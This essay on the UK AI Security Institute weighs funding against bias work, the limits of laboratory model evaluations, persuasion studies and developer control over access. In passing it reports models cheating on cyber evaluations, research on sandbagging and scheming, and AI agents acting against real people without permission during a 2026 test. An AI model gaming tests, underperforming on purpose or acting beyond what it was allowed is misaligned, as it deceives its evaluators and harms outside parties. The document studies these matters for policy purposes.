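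None of this determines what ministries fund. A few ministers and officials decide AISI's budget, and they respond to events and to each other as well as to voters. The government announced its latest increase for AISI on 24 October 2026. The Straits Times reported that two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The shutdowns probably influenced the announcement more than any survey could. Kyle also dropped bias from the institute's work less than a year after these experiments, which would have been difficult if public worry reliably decided that work.

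### Research effort

The most detailed count for research is in *Whose Safety?* (2026) by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, who believe that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. The paper examines 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability, or everything else. A second pass with longer instructions removed papers for which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

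Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213. The conferences grew a little less than threefold over those years, so ethics papers, which nearly quadrupled, slightly increased their share of the total. If safety research were displacing ethics research, that share would normally have fallen. Paper counts cannot rule out the possibility that ethics would have grown even faster if safety had been less attractive to students and funders.

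The same data give strong support to a different complaint, that the people whom AI affects are missing from safety research. The main findings about the 2,182 safety papers are these:

- 37% of them frame no harm at all.
- 11.3% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers.
- Eight mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.

The second figure needs care because Silva and Oduro did not count a mention of catastrophic risk on its own as harm to people. Their definitions also put most research on social bias in language models in the ethics class, which creates some of the gap. They acknowledge this and offer a check that does not depend on the classes. Among 254 papers in which race was an important topic, only three used the vocabulary of safety to describe the racial harm. Several of the others found that safety measures, such as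 filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English, but still presented this as a problem of ethics.

The model's labels look reliable enough for these conclusions. Labels from a different company's model matched them on 85% of papers for whether the abstract mentioned social harm, and on almost all papers for whether it named Black communities. After correcting for chance, the two sets of labels matched less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to count, so the totals are less certain than the findings about race.

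The awkward number for critics is 1.3%. That is the share of safety papers, 28 in all, whose main subject was one of four topics closely tied to catastrophe:

- scheming and deception by models (14 papers)
- tests for dangerous capabilities (11)
- control of models that may not cooperate (2)
- biological risk (1)

Few of the safety papers were about catastrophe, though it may still dominate the field in other ways. Almost three-quarters instead dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

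Fear of catastrophe may still be the main motive for the research. Silva and Oduro gave each paper a single main topic and did not record why its authors chose it. Someone who studies a model's internal workings may do so out of fear that people will lose control of later models, and a red-teaming paper may include requests for help with weapons. The count also omits workshops, preprints and industry reports, where a good deal of work on dangerous capabilities appears. So 1.3% is a low estimate of research on catastrophe, and it does not measure how far fear of catastrophe drives the field. The count does rule out the claim that papers about bioweapons and rogue AI have crowded papers about discrimination out of the conferences.

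Silva and Oduro draw a harsher conclusion, that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is. Their counts fit that explanation, but they also fit a more ordinary one, that people who study models and people who study institutions have divided the work according to their training. That would not excuse a safety researcher who ignores harm caused by a safety filter, but it would call for a different remedy.

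An earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), reached a similar result with a much wider definition of safety. It covered 383 papers, collected by searching two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and adding influential papers that the search had missed. It sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that makes a system fail, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes the few papers directly about existential risk.

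Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search words included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, whereas Silva and Oduro deliberately put most such work in a separate class. The finding that catastrophe is a small subject is more credible because it holds under two such different definitions. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh closed their search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, so their review describes the field before any government institute could have changed it. It also leaves out the online forums where people worried about existential risk do much of their arguing.

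Measuring displacement directly would require following individual researchers to see whether those who wrote about fairness in 2021 had moved to safety by 2025. Roytburg and Miller come closest, with a map of who writes papers with whom. Of the 6,442 papers they mapped, 2,874 are on safety alone, 2,959 are on ethics alone and 609 mix the two. They calculate that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one of the two fields.

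That much separation suggests that safety research could grow without taking ethics researchers away from their existing projects. But about half of the authors with at least two papers had some connection to both fields, so many could move to safety if funding shifted there, though a map of collaborations doesn't show how many have.

### Public money

The British government spends more on AISI than on some of the bodies that deal with discrimination. The 2025 Spending Review allotted AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That was part of £2 billion for AI, which Highways Magazine reported covers the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury then announced a further £120 million for AISI, along with £23 million for the AI Economics Institute, a government-backed body that studies AI's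 effects on jobs, productivity and living standards.

| Funding | Amount | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, its own stated budget | £66m | One year | £66m |
| AISI, 2025 Spending Review | £240m | Four years | £60m |
| AISI, October 2026 increase | £120m | Not stated | Not known |
| AI Economics Institute, October 2026 increase | £23m | Three years | £7.7m |
| EHRC, entire budget | £17.1m | One year | £17.1m |

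The first two rows describe largely the same money, so adding them together would count most of it twice. AISI's stated budget is almost four times the EHRC's. The October increase equals about seven years of the EHRC's budget and is about five times the increase for the AI Economics Institute. If the government spreads the £120 million over three years, AISI will have around £106 million a year, roughly six times what the EHRC has. These figures come from announcements and statements rather than audited accounts, and the EHRC's is the one its chair gave to Parliament, but errors of a few million pounds would still leave AISI with a much larger budget than the EHRC.

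AI is only a small part of the EHRC's work, so the gap in spending on AI must be much larger than four to one. But budgets do not necessarily reflect levels of concern, because AISI's work is more expensive. Testing frontier models takes costly computing and staff whom AI companies also want to hire, while a regulator that wins one good case can change the behaviour of thousands of employers, who pay for the changes themselves.

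The ICO does not fit easily into this comparison because most of the money for its data-protection work comes from fees paid by organisations that handle personal data. If ministers gave AISI nothing next year, those fees would stay the same. AISI could only displace the ICO's work in some other way, for instance by hiring away the ICO's technical staff.

The October package gives a clearer idea of the government's priorities. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology industry's trade association, puts the package at more than £700 million, including more than £415 million for security. Besides AISI's share, the security money includes £165 million for protection against biological threats and £130 million for two cyber-defence programmes. HM Treasury lists nothing specifically for preventing discrimination, and nothing for the EHRC or the ICO. The nearest item is a £60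 million scheme to buy new technology for health and care and for AI security, assurance and safe adoption. Some of that could pay for checks on bias, but the announcement does not require it.

A critic can fairly conclude from this that ministers care more about security than about discrimination, but not that AISI's money came from the people who fight discrimination. The EHRC's budget had already been flat for 11 years when the government founded AISI, so something else was keeping it down, and AISI made no visible difference to it.

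The government cannot spend AISI's £120 million on anything else, whether that is tackling discrimination, roads, hospitals or tax cuts. The displacement argument works only if the money would otherwise have gone to tackling discrimination. Judging by the rest of the package, it was more likely to have gone to computer chips or British AI companies. Evidence that the Treasury had turned down a bid from the EHRC in order to fund AISI would change this assessment, as would evidence that officials had closed a fairness programme to free staff for security work.

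The nearest thing to such a case is inside AISI. If researchers moved from work on bias to the criminal-misuse team that Kyle announced at the same time, that would be clear displacement. But his department insisted that bias had never been a priority, in which case there was little work to displace.

### Whether work on both can grow together

Defenders of the catastrophic-risk focus often reply that concern about one danger of AI increases the money and expertise available for addressing others. Some cases support this claim. Ministers set up AISI largely because they feared extreme risks, and it went on to study political persuasion as well. A British government probably would not have built a laboratory of that size to study persuasion alone.

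The AI Economics Institute is a weaker example. The government gave it new money in a package justified mainly by security threats, but might have done so anyway because of public worry about jobs. The Chancellor, John Healey, said he shared workers' concerns about AI. The institute's inclusion in the same announcement as AISI does not show that AISI helped it get the money.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and told federal agencies to act on discrimination, privacy and the effects of AI on workers. The White House was evidently able to address documented harms in the same order as catastrophic risks. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so both subjects lost that support.

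Some companies also address catastrophic risks and other harms together. Most large developers have published rules for when a dangerous capability should trigger extra safeguards, and these mainly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. Nvidia's rules include unlawful discrimination "at scale", which triggers a compulsory ethics committee review, and Cohere's include discriminatory results from ordinary use. A procedure designed for catastrophes can evidently handle discrimination too, although most developers have chosen not to use it for that.

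Work on ordinary harms may also build support for work on catastrophic ones. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that visible short-term benefits can help justify and sustain long-term spending on existential risk. She agrees with the critics that a focus on extinction does damage when it crowds out other research or erodes public trust. In her view, a government that wants lasting support for AISI has a reason to let it work on problems that people already have.

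The reply's weakness is that shared growth depends on whoever controls the budget. Money raised by fear of catastrophe paid for some of AISI's research on society, but nobody promised that the research would continue, and Kyle was able to exclude bias from the institute's work just by announcing it. A body with its own legal duty to deal with discrimination, such as the EHRC, is harder to redirect, but ministers can still leave it short of money, as its frozen budget shows.

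## The objection that testing models in a laboratory misses harm in use

Some critics would still doubt AISI's method even if the government told it to study bias again and paid for the work. They argue that AISI mostly tests models in isolation, whereas harm happens when particular people use a product for a particular purpose.

### How a model evaluation runs

The fullest account of the method is AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. An evaluation goes roughly as follows:

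1. Staff choose a model, usually one likely to match or beat the best so far, and a danger to test for. They favour dangers that could do the most harm and those on which government has special expertise.
2. They work out a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how an ability could lead to harm. For example, it might trace how skill at coding could help someone attack critical infrastructure.
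3. They design tasks to stand in for those steps. The real act is often too dangerous to try, so they use a safer substitute and consult specialists on whether it is a fair one.
4. They try to get the model's best performance by rewording prompts, giving it software tools, training it further or breaking its safeguards. Evaluators call this elicitation.
5. They score the answers and compare them with the results of people or other models.
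6. If the results are worrying or surprising, they run slower and more thorough tests before they report.

Many of the cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. A program can mark these because each has a single correct answer. For its first published results, AISI (2024) had experts write ten such tasks privately to be certain the answers were not in any model's training data.

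Automated tests take a few days. Specialists may then spend a week or two probing the model by hand. In the most serious cases, AISI may run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. Such a study shows how people use the model, but it is too slow and expensive to run for every danger. In 2024 AISI described this sequence as an ideal it was still working towards.

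AISI acknowledged that its automated tests do not mirror real-world use and that nobody should draw strong conclusions from them alone. It also accepted that factors outside an AI system can affect the risk, which makes the risk hard to assess by evaluating only the system.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that such tests can show that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, because a different prompt or tool might have produced a better result. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is mainly concerned with human extinction, so doubts about these tests are not limited to people who think catastrophic risk gets too much attention.

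### The Ada Lovelace Institute's three reasons

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) gave three reasons why evaluations could not determine whether AI products are safe in real-world conditions. The institute drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluation or on safety in fields such as medicines.

Its first reason was that developers can game the tests, either by training a model on the questions or by choosing which tests to use. AISI has a fairly good answer, because it writes private tasks and chooses its own tests. But models can now distort the results even when their developers are honest. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also studied sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability during a test. Because cheating raises scores and sandbagging lowers them, testers cannot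 correct the results by adjusting every score in the same direction.

The institute was also concerned that AISI might test one version of a model while the public used another. Small changes to a product can alter the model's behaviour or override its safety features. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides a later example from AISI's own research. It compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size. The version from March 2025 was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower. Testing only the older version would have made the newer one seem less persuasive and more accurate than it was.

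AISI tests some models before and after release, and it has said that a more sophisticated approach would repeat the tests after significant updates. When it published its first results in May 2024, it declined to say which companies' models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*, so outsiders could not check how well those early tests matched the products on sale.

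The institute's most fundamental reason was that safety is "not an inherent property that can be evaluated in a vacuum". Engineers who test an aircraft engine know fairly well how airlines will use it, but a company can build a tutor, a legal adviser or a companion on the same language model, and each can fail in different ways and harm different people. *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023), written for the institute before the Bletchley summit, had made the same argument. It said that risk does not simply grow with a system's capabilities, and that systems far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in a new setting.

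### What the institute's 2024 study found

The evidence behind *Safety first?* appeared that July in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024). Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts around the beginning of 2024. Four worked for AI developers, four for independent evaluators, and the other eight mostly for universities. The main findings were:

- Evaluations are useful, but they are not sufficient to establish that a model or a product built on it is safe.
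- The field had no agreed terminology or standard set of methods.
- Rewording a prompt slightly could change a model's score, which made many results unreliable.
- Evaluators often could not get access to models or data, and results did not always change what companies released.
- The tests seemed to suit companies and academics better than regulators or the public, and affected communities had little part in designing them.

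The interviews record the informed opinions of a small group of people in the field about what is wrong with testing. They don't measure how often a model that passed its tests went on to cause harm. The researchers also criticised evaluators for leaving out affected communities, but interviewed only experts.

The institute also ranked the ways governments could use the evaluations then available, with exploratory research first and mandatory testing before release last. AISI's work is mostly exploratory, the use the institute ranked highest. Two months earlier, however, the institute had said that a testing regime is meaningful only if a regulator can refuse approval. It argues that evaluation methods will not develop in the public interest until regulators have such powers. That may be true, but regulators would then have the power to refuse approval based on tests that are not yet good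 enough for that purpose.

Testing has changed a good deal since those interviews. AISI now gives models long tasks as agents, which can use software and act over many steps, and its staff study records of what the agents did as well as the final scores. It has found that models achieve more when testers let them use more computing power, so older tests with tight computing limits may have underestimated them. The laboratory is also less separate from the outside world than it was. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's permission.

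The new tests are more realistic, but they mainly examine what a capable agent or attacker might do. They do not track what happens when people use a product in an office or a clinic. In May 2026, Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reported that the institute still saw difficulties in measuring effects on society and later harm.

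### Three layers of testing

Critics who want more than tests of models often favour sociotechnical evaluation, which means testing a system together with its users, its setting and the people it affects. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide it into three layers:

- Capability: what the system does in isolation. For misinformation, testers might measure how often a chatbot makes false statements.
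- Human interaction: what happens when people use it. Testers might study whether users believe the false statements, and whether some groups believe them more than others.
- Systemic impact: what happens to institutions, the economy or society once many people use it. Researchers might study whether the public trusts the news less.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes capability results as early indicators of harm, but not sufficient evidence of it. For example, a chatbot that is often wrong about something nobody asks it might do less harm than one that is rarely wrong but fools nearly everyone when it is.

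An invented example shows how a model can do well in the first layer and a product built on it can still do harm. Suppose that a company builds a hiring tool on a model that has passed every test for dangerous capabilities. An employer uses the tool on 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. It selects 30 people from group A and 21 from group B. The ratio of the selection rates is:

21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

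Under the four-fifths guideline, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence that a selection method works against a group. The tool would have met the guideline if it had selected at least 24 people from group B. But the guideline is only a rough check, because a method with a low ratio may be lawful if it measures what the job requires. The numbers here are also small, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in seven even if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. If the same rates held for 1,000 applicants from each group, the gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

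Tests for dangerous capabilities would not reveal this gap, because they do not involve ranking job applicants. A test for bias in the underlying model could miss it too. Suppose AISI swapped the names on otherwise identical CVs and the model treated them equally. The company that sells the tool might still have instructed the model to reject anyone with a break in employment of more than a year. If 33 people in each group were otherwise good enough, but 3 in group A and 12 in group B had taken such a break, the tool would select 30 people from group A and 21 from group B.

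The model in this example followed its instructions perfectly. The gap comes from the seller's rule and the applicants' work histories, and AISI would see neither if it had only the model. The employer could find the gap just by counting whom the tool selected. A laboratory could also find it, but would need the finished tool and a realistic set of CVs. The example is therefore a strong argument against relying on tests of the underlying model, but a weaker one against laboratory testing in general.

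If thousands of employers bought the same tool, it might shut people with career breaks out of an entire occupation. No single employer could discover that from its own records, so somebody would have to study the job market as a whole.

### Who designs the tests

A recruiter would probably think of career breaks sooner than a machine-learning engineer would. The philosopher Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger, a professor of human-data interaction, made this kind of argument in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* in autumn 2023. The government had just published its plans for the taskforce that became AISI, saying it needed "more technical experts". Vallor and Luger agreed, but argued that technical experts alone would repeat old mistakes.

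Vallor and Luger gave two main examples. Engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and women died in crashes at much higher rates. The designers of pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, did not make sure they were accurate for darker-skinned patients, and during the Covid pandemic the devices routinely missed dangerously low oxygen in some of them. Vallor and Luger wanted experts in law, ethics, social science and design to work alongside the engineers. They also pointed out that no engineer is trained to decide whose values an AI system should follow.

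The examples support their argument about expertise, but they also show that laboratory tests can detect such harms. Crash tests are laboratory tests, and using a female dummy improves them. Researchers can try an oximeter on volunteers with different skin tones before any hospital buys it. In both cases somebody had to realise that the test left people out, and a more varied team is more likely to notice.

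The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in AISI's founding document that governments needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise", a broader approach than the one Vallor and Luger feared. The institute has since run some very large studies of people.

### AISI's experiments on persuasion

The largest study was the one that compared the two versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom worked at AISI, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

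Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and those told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added only about 0.4 points. But greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change in their opinions remained.

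These results give the critics some support, because a model's power to persuade depended more on its instructions and later training than on its size. Testing only the base model would have missed much of that power.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people. This team also included AISI staff, and its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, changed opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems changed them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply in a short time.

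One of the experiments gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. Donations are better evidence than a change on an opinion scale because they show what people did, although giving away part of a small bonus is easier than giving from one's own savings.

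When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on willingness to donate after about four and a half months. The participants had volunteered for online studies, and both teams doubted that people would have such long political conversations with a chatbot in ordinary life.

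All this work belongs to the human-interaction layer. It refutes the claim that AISI looks only at models in isolation, and it uses larger samples than most social scientists can afford. It does not cover the systemic layer, because these experiments cannot show whether chatbots have changed an election result or made public debate less truthful.

### Its findings on emotional reliance

AISI's work on emotional reliance is closer to everyday life but less rigorous. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI surveyed 2,028 people about using AI for companionship, emotional support and social interaction. A third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, according to GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support*, while 5% used bots designed as friends or romantic partners. Most of this use therefore seems to involve general-purpose chatbots, which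 makes it a reasonable subject for an institute that tests them.

The researchers also studied an online forum for users of CharacterAI, an AI companion app. Negative posts rose sharply during outages, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. Because the outages happened in ordinary use, these reactions are useful evidence that some people had become attached. But people who complain about an outage are likely to be the most attached, so the posts cannot show how common the problem is. The survey also cannot show whether emotional use harms or helps people.

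Researchers can learn more about harm by following the same users over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers 1,182 users of the same app, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. However, almost two-thirds of the participants did not return, and the researchers could only partly correct for that. People whose lives were getting worse for other reasons may also have turned to the app, so the result does not prove that the app caused the decline.

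An experiment can better establish cause, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports one that compared chatbots adjusted to seek a relationship with users against chatbots adjusted to avoid one. The relationship-seeking versions slightly improved people's mood in the moment but brought no long-term benefit to their well-being. A test limited to a single conversation would have made them look beneficial, which is a good reason to test such products for longer.

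AISI has begun other work on how AI is used in practice. It has analysed 177,000 software tools made for AI agents to see what the agents do, studied how voters use chatbots for political information, and run a pilot study on productivity at work. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) also announced research with Google DeepMind on AI's emotional and economic effects. These projects come closer to the systemic layer, but none of them would find the fault in the invented hiring tool.

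### Whether the objection is to laboratories or to relying on them

The Ada Lovelace Institute does not want AISI to stop laboratory testing, and wrote in *Safety first?* that there are "valuable tests to be done in a lab setting". Andrew Strait, its associate director, said that evaluations were "worth investing in" as long as governments used them alongside other tools, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. AISI has never claimed that its tests show a system to be safe, so the two institutes largely agree about what a laboratory test can prove.

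The Ada Lovelace Institute and AISI differ over what the government still needs. The Ada Lovelace Institute complained that AISI's approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems are safe. AISI can fairly reply that it never offered such assurance, but a minister who wants to know whether a product is safe still has nobody else to ask. AISI's persuasion experiments do not provide this assurance either, because few people will spend nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their mind about a policy.

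How much laboratory testing misses also depends on the danger. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen, it matters little how most people use it, because one malicious user would be enough to cause harm. Testers would still need to know whether that person could get the materials and do the practical work, which they can partly learn from an uplift study. But a model's abilities reveal very little about whom a product built on it will discriminate against. The objection is therefore weakest against AISI's tests for weapons risks, and strongest against any suggestion that a model that passes them is ready to choose between job applicants.

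## The objection that developers set the terms

Many critics see AISI's reliance on developers for access to new models as part of the larger problem of these companies having too much influence over what AISI studies and makes public. They often call this regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers.

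Capture requires both company influence and a bad outcome. A company that persuades a government to do something sensible has not captured it, and governments can make bad decisions without company influence. AISI isn't a regulator, so the bad outcome in its case would be something like neglecting a serious danger or keeping quiet about an unsafe product.

Developers could influence AISI through the words the government uses, the people AISI hires, its access to models, and the subjects officials come to think important. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others.

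### How "frontier AI" became a government term

In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. It had a different name by the time of the Bletchley summit:

- In early July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and others for universities and think tanks. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.
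- Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. It defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models.
- In September the government renamed its group the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- In November the UK government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that "frontier" is an undefined, moving target that spares existing products. This fairly describes the Forum's definition. Read literally, it covers only models better than anything now available, so a model stops qualifying once it is released.

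The British definition at Bletchley was broader, covering models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones of the day, which includes the leading products already on sale. But a chatbot drops out of the category when better ones appear, even if millions of people still use it and it is as likely as before to give them bad medical advice.

Companies helped spread the term before the government adopted it, but that doesn't show that they chose what the taskforce tested. Officials may have found it a convenient word for the models they already wanted to study, and it drew attention to the products of the companies that promoted it. The vocabulary is better evidence that developers and officials were talking to each other than that either side was deferring to the other.

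### Who works for AISI, and where they go next

Several of AISI's senior staff came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and was one of Anderljung's co-authors, became chief technology officer in 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, joined as a research director. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers at the time, so a few senior staff from these companies could have strongly influenced its methods.

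The institute would be hard to staff any other way, because few people outside these companies have worked on the largest models. AISI pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, so its recruits have usually given up money to join. But they may still share their former colleagues' assumptions about which dangers are serious, or expect to work with them again.

People have also moved from British AI policy to the companies. Sunak, who founded AISI as Prime Minister, left office in July 2024. In October 2025 he became a senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, according to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which advised former ministers on new jobs. While he was in office, both companies had promised to give AISI access to their models.

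Matt Clifford's case caused more trouble. He had been Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit and vice-chair of the taskforce that became AISI. By 2026 he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research with public money, much of it related to AI. On 2 September he announced that he was joining Anthropic, and he planned to keep his post at ARIA.

Chi Onwurah called this a "clear conflict of interest" in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied that officials had known of the plan since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, such as Clifford's withdrawal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford resigned four days after the announcement but stayed on until November while the government looked for a successor. In the Business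 and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked whether ministers would review the rules on moving between senior policy jobs and technology companies.

None of this shows that Clifford or Sunak favoured a company while in government, and Clifford's conflict concerned ARIA, not AISI. But officials initially thought one person could both work for Anthropic and chair a public body that funds AI research, which suggests they were too relaxed about such conflicts.

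Shared funding networks are harder to assess. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes how people interested in effective altruism and existential risk built up AI safety as a field. It covers four of the field's activities: online forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, research, and prize competitions. A few donors paid for much of this, above all Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Members of the community went on to take jobs in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

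According to Ahmed and colleagues, these activities reinforce each other. A newcomer might learn about the field on a forum, get career advice from its users, and apply to a funder who shares their outlook. An official who consulted a company, a think tank and an academic could therefore hear the same view three times and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

That is a real danger for AISI, but it is closer to groupthink than to corporate capture. Many people in this community think AI companies are reckless, and some want governments to stop them. Ian Hogarth, AISI's first chair, for example, had invested in Anthropic, but shortly before his appointment he published an essay calling for the race to build ever more powerful AI to slow down.

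### Access that developers can refuse

Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let AISI test their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. The government did not publish the exact terms. Amba Kak runs the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the technology industry. She warned at the summit that this consensus would stay "fragile" until lawmakers made it part of national regulation (Kak, 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). She also asked why a company would change a product in a way that hurt its profits, and whether evaluators had the incentives and resources to be independent.

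The arrangement seemed to be failing within six months. Politico reported in spring 2024 that London-based Google DeepMind had given AISI access before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without AISI testing it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then at Meta, complained that companies could not jump through hoops in every country.

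Politico relied partly on unnamed sources. Meta may not have broken a promise, since it was not among the four companies on the Ada Lovelace Institute's list. AISI's first published results, from tests in April 2024, covered only models that were already public. This is consistent with Politico's report, although AISI might have tested other models in secret.

Access later improved greatly. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations given Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. But Anthropic did not have to give AISI the next model, and on 1 September it launched Mythos 5.1 without doing so, although similar American organisations did get access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI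 had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had examined them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before companies shared the models with partners.

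The United States withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited a Telegraph report of 11 October. The widely quoted 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had gone without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks before the first report, but it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Access varied by model, and nobody outside has a full record of it.

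The September request was government pressure, so it is poor evidence that companies punish AISI for criticism. Anthropic said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to a set of American organisations and did not tell AISI the reason for its decision. Anthropic may have been following an earlier White House request or making its own choice.

The episode does show how weak AISI's position is. Narayan, the AI minister, lobbied for the reversal, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether it would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI now has reason to avoid upsetting both the developers and the American government. A British law compelling developers to give AISI access would make it less worried about upsetting them, but could leave them facing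 contradictory instructions from London and Washington.

### How dependence could soften criticism

AISI's dependence on developers can affect what it publishes even if nobody threatens it. If its staff found a serious weakness in a model a week before release, they could name the model in a public report, or they could tell the developer privately and mention the weakness months later without identifying the developer. Telling the developer privately would get the weakness fixed, keep instructions for exploiting it away from criminals and make the developer more willing to share its next model. A conscientious official might well choose this option every time, but after 20 such decisions the public would know very little about which companies' products were unsafe.

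The choice of what to test could shift in the same way. Developers have good reason to want free help from government experts in finding out whether a model could assist with a biological weapon. They may be less happy with a finding that the model discriminates, which rejected job applicants could use in court. If AISI's staff put the most effort into tests that developers welcome, the programme could become narrow without any company asking for it.

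In September 2026 AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" let AISI test a range of important models. The relationships evidently work most of the time, but AISI has to preserve them, which a body with a legal right of access would not need to do. Other researchers have the same difficulty. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies are especially hard to study because they restrict the data that policymakers need.

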